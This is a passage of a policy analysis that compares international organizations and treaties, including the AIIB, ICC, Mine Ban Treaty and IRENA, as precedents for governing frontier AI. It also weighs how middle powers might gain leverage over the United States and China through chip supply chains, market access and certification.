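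The Obama administration pressed its allies to stay out of the bank. It doubted that the bank would meet high standards on lending, corruption and the environment, and many observers thought it also feared a rival to the World Bank, in which the United States has the largest vote. The United States and Japan stayed out, but Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea also applied before the deadline for founding members at the end of the month. The bank ended up with 57 founders and opened in January 2016.

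European governments had several reasons to join the bank. Britain wanted Chinese investment and hoped to make London a centre for trading China's currency. Founders could help write the bank's rules and would have a better claim to senior posts than later members. Ministers could also answer the American objection by saying they would raise the bank's standards from inside. Once Britain had decided to join, Germany and France had less reason to stay out, since their absence would no longer isolate the bank and might cost them influence with Beijing.

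Membership was also fairly cheap. Britain subscribed to about $3 billion of shares but had to pay in only a fifth, roughly $600 million, over several years. The rest was a guarantee that the bank could call on in an emergency. In return, Britain received shares, votes and a say in billions of dollars of lending.

A regulator has much less to offer its members than a bank does. A bank lends mainly to its members, so a country that wants loans has a direct reason to join. An AI regulator would ask its members to restrict their own companies, and countries that stayed out could still enjoy much of the resulting safety.

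A bank can still impose some rules on its borrowers. The AIIB requires them to meet its environmental and social standards on the projects it finances. An AI organization could similarly give members computing power on condition that they test the models they train with it. That might work well for a university in Kenya, but it would do little to restrain OpenAI or Alibaba, which can get computing power elsewhere.

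China provided about 30 per cent of the bank's initial capital and received about 26 per cent of the votes. Major changes, such as amending the charter, need 75 per cent, so China can block them alone. The founders almost certainly noticed the resemblance to the American veto in the IMF. China's veto evidently did not deter European governments from joining the bank, but they might object more strongly to a sponsor's veto in an organization that could close a laboratory.

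### How the great powers did a sponsor's four jobs

| Organization | Who called for it | Who paid at the start | What attracted or pressed others to join | Did the main sponsors submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | United States | All members, with extra American gifts | Nuclear technology and a say in the rules | Mostly exempt from compulsory inspections |
| WTO | Canada and the European Community, in talks the United States had sought | All members | Access to the American and European markets | Yes, until the United States disabled appeals |
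| League of Nations | United States, with Britain and France | All members | The peace settlement and hope of protection | The United States never joined |
| AIIB | China | All members, with China paying most | Loans, votes and good relations with Beijing | Yes, with a veto over major decisions |

Great powers did most of the convening, but this seems to be the part of a sponsor's job that least requires a great power. Canada helped put the WTO on the agenda, and middle powers showed in 2026 that they can bring governments together to discuss AI.

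The need for a rich founder also looks smaller than public-goods theory might suggest. The IAEA's regular budget for 1958 was under $3.5 million, and its members split the cost. Only the bank needed a lot of capital. An AI testing agency would cost more than a secretariat because it would need specialists and computing power, but a group of wealthy countries could probably afford it.

It is much harder to recruit members without great powers. The United States and the European Community could threaten to end trade rights because they controlled the markets, and China could offer capital because it had so much. American nuclear technology helped attract members to the IAEA, but the separate agreements with 42 countries show that a sponsor can also use such benefits to bypass its own organization.

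The most discouraging evidence for AI concerns whether great powers submit to a body's rules themselves. The Senate kept the United States out of the League, and the nuclear powers exempted themselves. China submits to the AIIB's rules, but they mainly govern loans. The WTO is the best counterexample, because it restricted what its most powerful members could do at home, but the United States eventually disabled its Appellate Body, which made the final rulings in disputes.

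### Did the sponsors choose easy cases?

Great powers tend to support organizations that suit their interests, that other governments already want, or that will barely restrict their freedom. Such organizations would be more likely to succeed even without a sponsor, so a high success rate among sponsored bodies could reflect which ones the sponsors chose rather than how much the sponsors helped.

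Suppose that easy projects succeed 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 10 per cent, whoever supports them. Great powers back 100 projects, of which 80 are easy, and smaller states back another 100, of which 20 are easy. On average, 66 of the great powers' projects would succeed, compared with 24 of the smaller states'. Great-power sponsorship would seem to almost triple the chance of success even though it had no effect.

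The bias could also make sponsorship look less effective than it is. Governments may turn to a great power because a problem is too hard for smaller states, and the difficulty of those problems would then make sponsored projects fail more often. Failed proposals are also easy to overlook, since most leave no building or staff behind. A list of existing organizations would include the IAEA but not the authority Baruch proposed.

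The United States sponsored both atomic plans, and both concerned the same technology. It failed in 1946 to create an authority with powers of ownership and punishment, but succeeded a decade later in creating a weak agency. This suggests that the difficulty of the task mattered more than who the sponsor was. The comparison is imperfect, since by then Stalin had died and the Soviet Union had built its own bomb.

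An AI body would find it easy to win a sponsor if it shared technology, trained officials or lent money, and hardest if it could stop the sponsor's own companies from building a model. None of these four organizations had to do anything that difficult. The WTO came closest, but it offered its sponsors larger markets in return, and their exporters had lobbied for it.

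## Organizations attempted without the great powers

Governments have created several treaties and organizations while the United States, China or both stayed outside. Bower writes in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the main theories of international relations have trouble explaining these cases, because the states that seem to matter most for enforcing rules are absent.

France took part in every case below, and Britain in most. Both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, so anyone who counts them as great powers will find almost no examples of cooperation without one. For AI, the more useful question is how far a coalition can get without the United States and China.

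### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is the coalition's best precedent because its founders gave it more authority than most international organizations have. It can try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and it has issued warrants for serving heads of government.

Canada chaired the group of states that campaigned for the International Criminal Court, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the International Criminal Court*. When the founding conference opened in Rome in June 1998, the group had more than 50 members, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, urged delegates to create "a court that is worth having", as Human Rights Watch (1998) reported. The Canadian diplomat Philippe Kirsch chaired the main negotiating committee.

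The United States had wanted a court, but not one that could try Americans without American consent. It proposed that the court have jurisdiction over non-members only if they accepted it. Norway moved that the committee take no action on the proposal and won by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998). The conference then adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China said they had voted against it, and China argued that states should have adopted the text by consensus. If consensus had been required, there would probably have been no court, or a much weaker one.

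The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 and has 125 members. Japan joined in 2007, but the United States, China and Russia remain outside. Their citizens can still face trial for crimes committed on a member's territory. However, the court has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite the court's warrant for his arrest.

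The United States has both opposed the International Criminal Court and supported some of its investigations. In 2002 Congress authorized the president to free any American held by the court, by force if necessary, and Washington pressed about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over. But in 2005 it let the Security Council refer the conflict in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 the United States and China both voted to refer Libya. Both governments evidently found the court useful for pursuing officials of other countries.

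The United States no longer tolerates the International Criminal Court (ICC). In July 2026 the State Department announced a campaign to "systematically disable the ICC's ability to operate", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Vows Campaign to End ICC ‘Threat’ to Americans* (2026). On 22 September President Trump called on every member to leave the court, as Anderson (2026) reports in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*. On 9 October the United States, which had previously sanctioned only individual officials, sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." as quoted by Lee (2026) in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*.

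*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the sanctions would punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. The Treasury issued a 180-day licence for the transactions that keep the court running, so the full effect begins on 7 April 2027. It also exempted information technology services, according to *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026). That exemption would matter even more to an AI agency, which would probably test American models on American chips or cloud services. Without it, Washington could stop much of the agency's work even if no member left.

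Five members of the International Criminal Court announced their withdrawal within a year. Chad did so four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, but Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger accused the court of selective justice and neocolonialism, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). American pressure therefore explains some of the departures but not all. Iva Vukušić, a researcher at Utrecht University, asked whether the remaining members are willing to defend the court if doing so means losing something real.

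In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia also issued a joint warning. The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026) reports that they called the immunity of state officials, which would protect Putin among others, "of paramount importance". The three governments agree on little else about international law, so a coalition that founds an AI body with real authority should not assume that rivalry between the great powers will protect it.

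So far the members have stayed united. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that on 7 December they unanimously created a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate over the sanctions, and did not adopt the American demands to limit the court's powers. Van den Berg reports that several diplomats privately see room to clarify whether the court can prosecute serving leaders of non-members, so the unanimity may not last through the negotiations.

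### The Mine Ban Treaty

Axworthy had used a similar approach a year before Rome. Governments had been discussing landmines in consensus-based UN forums, where any participant could block a ban. At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he surprised the delegates by inviting them back within 14 months to sign a treaty that did not yet exist, and only states that wanted a ban needed to come.

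Austria drafted the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean Peninsula and more time to comply, and withdrew from the talks when the other governments refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty. By 2024 it had about 165 members, but the United States, China and Russia had still not joined, as Delval and Rogers (2026) recount in *Legality and Reality*.

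The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to make, use, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must also destroy their stocks and clear their minefields by set deadlines. The treaty has a small support office but no inspectors, and members report on themselves. Governments thus adopted a strict common rule, normally the third step of centralization, without creating much of an organization.

Some countries outside the treaty changed their conduct. In 2014 President Obama gave up antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea. Trump reversed the policy in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending such mines to Ukraine. The treaty probably made mines more embarrassing for American presidents, but it wasn't the only cause of American restraint, because the United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. Russia, which is also outside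 the treaty, has laid them across Ukraine in enormous numbers.

Russia's conduct has also led five members to leave the treaty, all of which cited its invasion of Ukraine. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland were due to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Human Rights Watch objects in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the five states are putting civilians at unnecessary risk.

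Only about three per cent of the members left, but they had the most reason to fear a powerful state that had never joined. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have since signed the Støre-Stubb call on frontier AI. If a future AI treaty restricted military uses and Russia ignored it, these governments might again have to decide whether to leave.

### The International Renewable Energy Agency

Germany thought the International Energy Agency, which rich oil-importing countries had founded in the 1970s, paid too little attention to wind and solar power. With help from Spain and Denmark, Germany called a conference in Bonn on 26 January 2009, where 75 states signed the statute of a new International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The United States and China did not sign.

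The United Arab Emirates offered generous funding and won the headquarters for Abu Dhabi, beating Bonn. Two states that were not great powers therefore shared the sponsor's role, with Germany convening and the UAE paying much of the early cost.

The United States signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in June 2009, soon after Obama took office. The statute took effect in July 2010, and the United States ratified it in 2011. China announced in January 2013 that it would join and was a member by 2014. IRENA now has about 170 members. Its history shows that a coalition can start an organization and have both great powers join within five years.

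But IRENA asks very little of them. It collects data, gives advice and helps governments plan, which puts it on the second step of the scale. It cannot require any country to build a wind farm or close a coal plant. China also makes most of the world's solar panels, so it had a commercial interest in the agency's success. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agency that trained officials and compared tests.

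The United States may not remain a member of IRENA for long. IRENA was one of the 66 organizations that Trump ordered the government to leave in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *US withdraws from IRENA* (2026). Its director-general, Francesco La Camera, regretted the decision in a statement (IRENA, 2026) and later said that the agency could manage. The United States provided more than a fifth of the core budget. Under the statute, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year in which a member gives formal notice, and the member must keep paying until then. IRENA started without American money but came to rely on it, and any coalition that plans to bring in the great powers later runs the same risk.

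### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters that belong to no country, about half the planet's surface. Governments adopted it at the UN in June 2023, after talks led by the Singaporean diplomat Rena Lee. It received its sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025 and took effect on 17 January 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. The United States signed in 2023, but the Senate has not approved it.

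Its members can create protected areas by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. A state that loses the vote can opt out of a particular area, but only on limited grounds. This power goes well beyond IRENA's and is close to the third step of centralization. The members have not used it yet because their first full conference is not due until January 2027.

The treaty is a weaker test of the coalition thesis than its date suggests, because American diplomats helped write it and China ratified it in late 2025, before it took effect. China has the largest distant-water fishing fleet, so its membership makes the protected areas much more likely to succeed. Support from one great power may matter a lot when that power does a large share of the activity being regulated.

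The United States can still weaken the law of the sea system from outside. It never joined the UN's 1982 convention, though it accepted most of the rules in practice. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed, bypassing the authority the convention created to regulate such mining.

### The campaign for a World Environment Organization

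No coalition in these cases had to bring existing organizations together, which supporters of a central AI body would eventually need to do. France and its allies tried this in environmental policy, but their campaign to turn the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) into a World Environment Organization failed.

The UN created UNEP in 1972 and based it in Nairobi. It is a programme of the General Assembly with no founding treaty, and most of its money comes from voluntary contributions. Governments meanwhile made separate treaties on climate, biodiversity, the ozone layer, endangered species and other environmental issues. Each treaty had its own members and staff, with the climate secretariat in Bonn and the biodiversity secretariat in Montreal. Each also held its own meetings, and a small environment ministry could hardly send someone to all of them.

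*World Environment Organization* traces the idea of a single environmental agency to the American strategist George Kennan, who wanted one for "a small group of advanced nations". In 1997 Germany, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore proposed a global organization with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as its main pillar. President Jacques Chirac of France took up the idea and put it to the General Assembly in 2003. By 2007 the European Union had formally proposed upgrading UNEP, a proposal that Meyer-Ohlendorf and Knigge (2007) analyse in *A United Nations Environment Organization*.

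The upgrade would have made UNEP a specialized agency, like the World Health Organization (WHO). Such an agency has its own treaty and governing body, and its members owe regular dues. The WHO's assembly can also adopt certain health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. According to Dawn's *Pakistan abreast of proposed environment debate*, the new organization would have stayed in Nairobi, which helped attract African support.

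In February 2007 Chirac gathered ministers, scientists and campaigners from more than 60 countries in Paris. He called for an organization "to which all countries belong" and announced a pioneer group of supporters, according to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations. More than 40 governments endorsed his appeal, but the United States, China, Russia and India did not.

Critics of the French plan could oppose it while admitting that the existing system had flaws. Some analysts told Inter Press Service that UNEP and similar bodies worked well and needed only firmer political support, especially from rich countries such as France. Susan George, an activist who favoured a new organization, replied that UNEP was a mediating body with neither the money nor the legislative powers for the job. There were also many smaller reforms to choose from. *A World Environment* lists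 grouping related treaties together, finding more money, strengthening UNEP in its existing form and giving the World Trade Organization a larger environmental role. A government that disliked the French plan could support one of these and still present itself as a reformer.

In 2007, UN negotiators divided the proposed reforms into two tiers. The first contained changes that existing bodies could make under their current mandates, and the second, set aside for longer discussion, included the new world environment organization, as IISD reported. A draft followed in 2008, but the effort had stalled by February 2009, according to The Conversation's *Why is there still no world environment organisation*. Taking the easier reforms first was sensible if the aim was quick improvement, but it meant that France could no longer use them to make the new organization more attractive.

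The campaign continued after Chirac left office in May 2007. In January 2012 France's ecology minister, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, said that more than 100 countries supported the proposal, according to AFP's *100 countries back world environment agency* (2012). The figure came from a government promoting its own plan, but it is plausible. The European Union then had 27 members and the African Union 54, and both supported specialized-agency status.

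Governments were to decide whether to create a new environmental agency at the Rio+20 conference in June 2012. The United States opposed it. So did Brazil, the host, which had helped launch the idea in 1997 but now preferred a structure that gave economic development as much weight as the environment. China and India were also wary of an organization that might restrict their growth. The conference worked by consensus, so the agency's more than 100 supporters could not outvote these countries.

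At Rio, governments strengthened UNEP but did not make it a specialized agency. They opened its governing body, which had 58 seats, to every UN member, promised it more money from the UN's regular budget, and confirmed its role in coordinating environmental work across the UN. The enlarged governing body, renamed the UN Environment Assembly, first met in 2014. UNEP gained no power to bind anyone, and about 95 per cent of its income still comes from voluntary contributions. The separate environmental treaties kept their own secretariats.

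Great-power opposition was only one reason the plan failed. Brazil, a middle power, changed its position and split the developing countries. European governments mostly wanted a stronger authority, while many African governments also wanted more resources for Nairobi. France offered no large fund to win over the doubters and had nothing to threaten them with. We cannot tell whether the plan would have passed if the United States had been the only objector.

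The comparison with IRENA is more informative. Germany founded IRENA in 2009 with 75 signatures, but France could not upgrade UNEP in 2012 even with the support of more than 100 states. Germany's supporters wrote a new treaty, which they could do without anyone's permission. France's supporters wanted to change a body that belonged to every UN member, and to bring order to treaties whose members would each have had to agree. They could have founded a separate organization, but that would have added another body alongside UNEP and the treaty secretariats.

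Suppose ten secretariats could each save 5 a year by merging, and the new headquarters would cost 30. If all ten join, governments save 50, for a net gain of 20. If holdouts keep six separate, the other four save only 20, for a net loss of 10. A coalition can therefore have good reason to create something new but not to centralize.

A coalition in AI would face the same difficulty. Canada's technology stability board would be a new body, so its founders could start it when they liked, but they could not make the OECD, the UN Panel or China's organization in Shanghai hand over any work to it. They also could not force the change the way the United States and the European Community did in trade, by leaving the old agreement together.

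### What two comparative studies found

*Cooperating without America* (Brem and Stiles 2009) collects case studies of international rules made without American leadership, including the landmine ban, limits on child soldiers and controls on small arms. Each contributor tested whether theories based on power, shared interests or ideas best explained the result. The range of subjects makes it hard to dismiss the landmine treaty as a fluke. But in most of the cases states did reach some agreement, so the book, like a list of sponsored organizations, leaves out most of the failures.

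Robert Falkner's chapter in the book covers the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000 over American objections. The United States and a few other exporters grew most of the world's genetically modified crops. Under the protocol, an importing country can ask for a risk assessment before it admits living modified organisms, such as seeds, and can refuse them. The United States has never joined, but its exporters face these rules in the countries that have.

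Adam Bower's book *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) compares the Mine Ban Treaty with the International Criminal Court. He finds that both influenced states that never joined, because even critics had to answer for conduct that the treaties condemned. The Mine Ban Treaty had the stronger effect. Bower concludes that going ahead without the great powers "has not, on balance, been detrimental" to either cause, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Review*.

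His explanation for the difference is that the court intrudes further on sovereignty than a ban on one weapon does and needs more help from powerful states, which can investigate, share intelligence and put pressure on governments that shelter suspects. Those states can therefore obstruct it more easily. Inspecting frontier AI laboratories would be at least as intrusive and would depend even more on the states where the laboratories are.

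Bower's conclusion about the court also looks less secure than it did in 2017, because he wrote before the United States set out to dismantle the court and before five European states left the mine treaty. A defender could answer that the court and the treaty have outlived many predictions of failure and kept most of their members. Whether the court can pay its staff and suppliers after April 2027 will be a harder test than any Bower could study.

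### The sponsored and unsponsored cases compared

| Organization or treaty | Main sponsors | Great powers inside at the start | Authority gained | Later accession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (1957) | United States | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France | Inspections by consent, later compulsory for most states | China, 1984 |
| WTO (1995) | United States, European Community | United States and the main European powers | Binding rulings, until appeals stopped in 2019 | China, 2001; Russia, 2012 |
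| League of Nations (1920) | United States, Britain, France | Britain, France, Italy, Japan | Sanctions that members applied themselves | Germany, 1926; Soviet Union, 1934; never the United States |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (2016) | China | China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany | Conditions on its own loans | Canada, 2018; not the United States |
| ICC (2002) | Canada and the like-minded group | Britain, France | Trials of individuals, with arrests left to members | Japan, 2007; not the United States, China or Russia |
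| Mine Ban Treaty (1999) | Canada, with Austria and Norway | Britain, France | A binding ban, without inspectors | Mostly smaller states; not the United States, China or Russia |
| IRENA (2009) | Germany, with Spain and Denmark | France | Data and advice | United States, 2011, now leaving; China, by 2014 |
| High Seas Treaty (2026) | No single state | China, France | Protected areas by three-quarters vote, with opt-outs | Britain, Germany and Canada; not the United States |
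| World Environment Organization | France | Never founded | None; UNEP gained wider membership and some money | None |

The ICC has real authority even though neither the United States nor China sponsored it and both voted against it, so an organization can have such authority without either as a sponsor. The table does suggest that states outside an organization have seldom accepted restrictions that others wrote. The United States and China joined IRENA, but it restricted nobody. China did accept the WTO's rules, because it wanted access to other countries' markets.

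The cases differ most from AI in who carries out the activity being restricted. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty had mines to destroy, so they achieved a good deal by changing their own conduct. A middle power has no frontier laboratory to restrain, but its hospitals, police forces and armies use AI, and an agreement about how they use it could work much as the mine ban did.

The ICC is a closer analogy for an AI body, since it can prosecute citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. An AI body could similarly have jurisdiction over what American and Chinese companies do in its members' countries, but not over the training of a model in California. The Cartagena Protocol has the same limit, since a country can refuse imports of genetically modified seed but cannot stop it from being developed abroad. Imports of a dangerous AI model would be harder to block,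 because a model is far easier to copy across a border than maize is to ship.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match, because only nine states have them. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning them completely, which took effect in January 2021. None of the nine has joined or given up a warhead because of it. The treaty may slowly make the weapons less respectable, as the mine ban did for mines. But although about as many countries voted for it as voted to found the ICC, they had no authority over the arsenals they wanted to abolish.

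## Whether middle powers can move the frontier AI states

The countries that voted to ban nuclear weapons supplied very little that the nuclear powers needed. American and Chinese AI companies, however, rely on other countries for many of the machines, chips and chemicals behind their models. A coalition of middle powers could bargain with these supplies, or with access to its markets.

A supply gives a government leverage only if the buyer cannot quickly replace it and the government can both stop the sale and withstand any retaliation.

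### Dutch lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. They took about two decades to develop, and an American rival would probably need many years to develop a replacement.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but it has mostly used this power as the US wanted. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands restricted some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines too. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would leave the Dutch even less choice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American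 controls to their equipment.

The Dutch are still defending their right to sell to China, and refusing to sell to American customers would be a much bigger step. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In early December the parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European governments, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

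A Dutch embargo on the United States would also work slowly. ASML's biggest customers include chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and those chipmakers would suffer before any American AI company did. They could keep running the machines they already own for some time, though the machines need spare parts and regular servicing.

### Materials, memory and chips from East Asia

Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and a large share of its silicon wafers. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened the licensing of exports to South Korea of three chipmaking chemicals. South Korean factories kept running while their owners found other suppliers and helped domestic ones expand, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A complete halt would be harder to work around, but the episode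 suggests that even a partial restriction gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes.

South Korean companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of world HBM revenue and Samsung had 33 per cent (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*). HBM is a type of DRAM, and in the third quarter the two companies also took about two-thirds of all DRAM revenue, while the American company Micron took 20.6 per cent (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*).

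Restricting the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the fastest way for any middle power to put pressure on the frontier AI states, because the leading AI processors need it. But South Korea's SK hynix has long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, and its quarterly revenue recently passed 100 trillion won, about $75 billion (Hsiao 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). To restrict supply, the South Korean government would have to disrupt those contracts in the middle of a boom. South Korea also relies on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea.

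Taiwan should have the most leverage, but it can use little of it. Its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. TSMC now produces some advanced chips in Arizona, but no other company could replace its Taiwanese factories for years. Taiwan can hardly withhold chips from the United States, because it needs American weapons and might need American forces if China attacked. It has little left to withhold from Chinese AI developers, because American rules already restrict their access to its best chips.

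### The European market

The European Union can close its market without American permission, and no developer could quickly replace the EU's 450 million people as customers. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Washington's main defence is retaliation, such as tariffs.

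These powers depend on knowing which models are dangerous. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is as rough a guide as California's threshold. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the accompanying code of practice lets each company define its own risk levels.

Bello worries more that companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all. In October OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had kept internal. The EU could threaten to stop sales of OpenAI's other products unless the company disclosed more about such models, but that would probably require a new law.

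Governments can also use their own spending. Public authorities in the EU buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The study recommends that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit part of their procurement budgets to AI suppliers that meet conditions on security and control. These governments could add independent testing to the conditions without a treaty or US approval.

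### Data-centre sites, energy and expert staff

A government with spare electricity could require a company to admit inspectors in return for being allowed to build a data centre, and its courts could enforce the condition. But the company can choose another country before it builds, so several hosts would have to set the same terms. Once the data centre is built, the company has more to lose by leaving, though it can still move much of its work elsewhere.

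The US government also has some control over the chips in clusters that other countries own. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings notes that this would leave the project exposed to American jurisdiction even though Japan owns the cluster.

Expert staff are even harder to use as leverage. The United States and China employ about 70 per cent of the top AI researchers and hold about 90 per cent of the computing power, according to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026). Many of those researchers come from other countries, but a democratic government cannot order its citizens home from California. It can, however, hire enough researchers to run a good testing institute, which costs far less than building a frontier model.

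### Certification as a condition of trade

A coalition could get more leverage from its combined market by agreeing on a common condition of entry. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets minimum standards. It would leave national regulators to deal with companies, so that foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn a laboratory's secrets.

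Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The standards would then spread through trade, because an American company that wanted to sell in member countries would have a reason to lobby the US government for rules that met them, even if the United States had not joined.

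Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, which would discourage members from free riding on others' enforcement.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China recognizes foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

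These precedents offer middle powers limited help. The United States convened the 1944 conference that led to the aviation organization, and the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. The threat of exclusion worked partly because it meant losing access to the American market. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that the scheme could begin with "just a few major players". Those players may well have to include a great power.

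An AI scheme would also be harder to enforce at a border. An airliner is easy to identify, but software crosses borders unseen, and almost any product may soon involve AI in its design. The ban would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps covering only the most capable models and services built on them.

The middle powers do not yet have a common standard to certify against. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model and a numerical threshold. The other fifteen rely on written descriptions or on the kind of content a model produces. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that a strict version of the scheme could unravel if a few key markets left.

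Because certification depends on a company's government, good behaviour alone would not get the company into the market. Anthropic could pass every safety test and still lose its European customers if the United States had no adequate law. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to lobby for one, but in the meantime European hospitals and businesses would lose access to its models.

### The proposal to deter superintelligence

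In late 2025, researchers at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, proposed using economic pressure much more forcefully. They had already argued in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that access to advanced AI would largely determine which states held power. They expect the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI can do most AI research. Middle powers would then be left with what the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with a superpower and hopes the winner respects its sovereignty.

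To avoid this, they want middle powers to deter anyone from building superintelligence:

1. Governments sign an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. They define forbidden kinds of AI research and set a penalty for each in advance. Penalties rise from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
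4. In extreme cases, members treat dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As membership grows, staying outside becomes more costly. One superpower joins, and the other follows to avoid isolation.

Fixing the penalties in advance would make the threats more credible and spread any retaliation across all the members. The 20 per cent thresholds also protect early signatories, who would not have to confront a superpower until enough others had joined.

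But the population threshold is hard to reach. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea easily pass the economic test, but together they have only about 735 million people, 9 per cent of the world's population. To reach the threshold, they would need India or several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico. India did not sign the Støre-Stubb call at its launch, and Indonesia and Brazil helped found China's organization, WAICO.

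The plan also assumes that members can detect violations. A secret project in an American or Chinese laboratory might break the rules long before anyone outside noticed. The assumption that members could claim self-defence is even weaker. The UN Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model qualifies. A military strike on the United States or China would also risk nuclear war.

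Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that members would stay together while a superpower pressured them one by one. The first version of the proposal did not address this problem in detail. Its defenders can answer that a government would be hard to bribe or frighten if it believed that superintelligence would destroy its country or put it permanently under foreign control. Few governments act as if they believe this now. The researchers accept that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that expected to win within a few years, so their plan works best if governments adopt it early, before the danger is obvious.

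### How dependence limits the coalition

The United States can cut off other countries much faster than they can cut it off. The U.S. order that froze Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 was aimed at foreign users, but the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), calls the episode a reminder of how much the world depends on "the whims of the U.S. government". A lithography embargo against the United States might take years to have a comparable effect.

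Washington later lifted the restrictions. If it imposed them again, American companies would lose customers, some of whom would switch to cheap, open Chinese models. American threats to do so therefore become weaker as those models improve.

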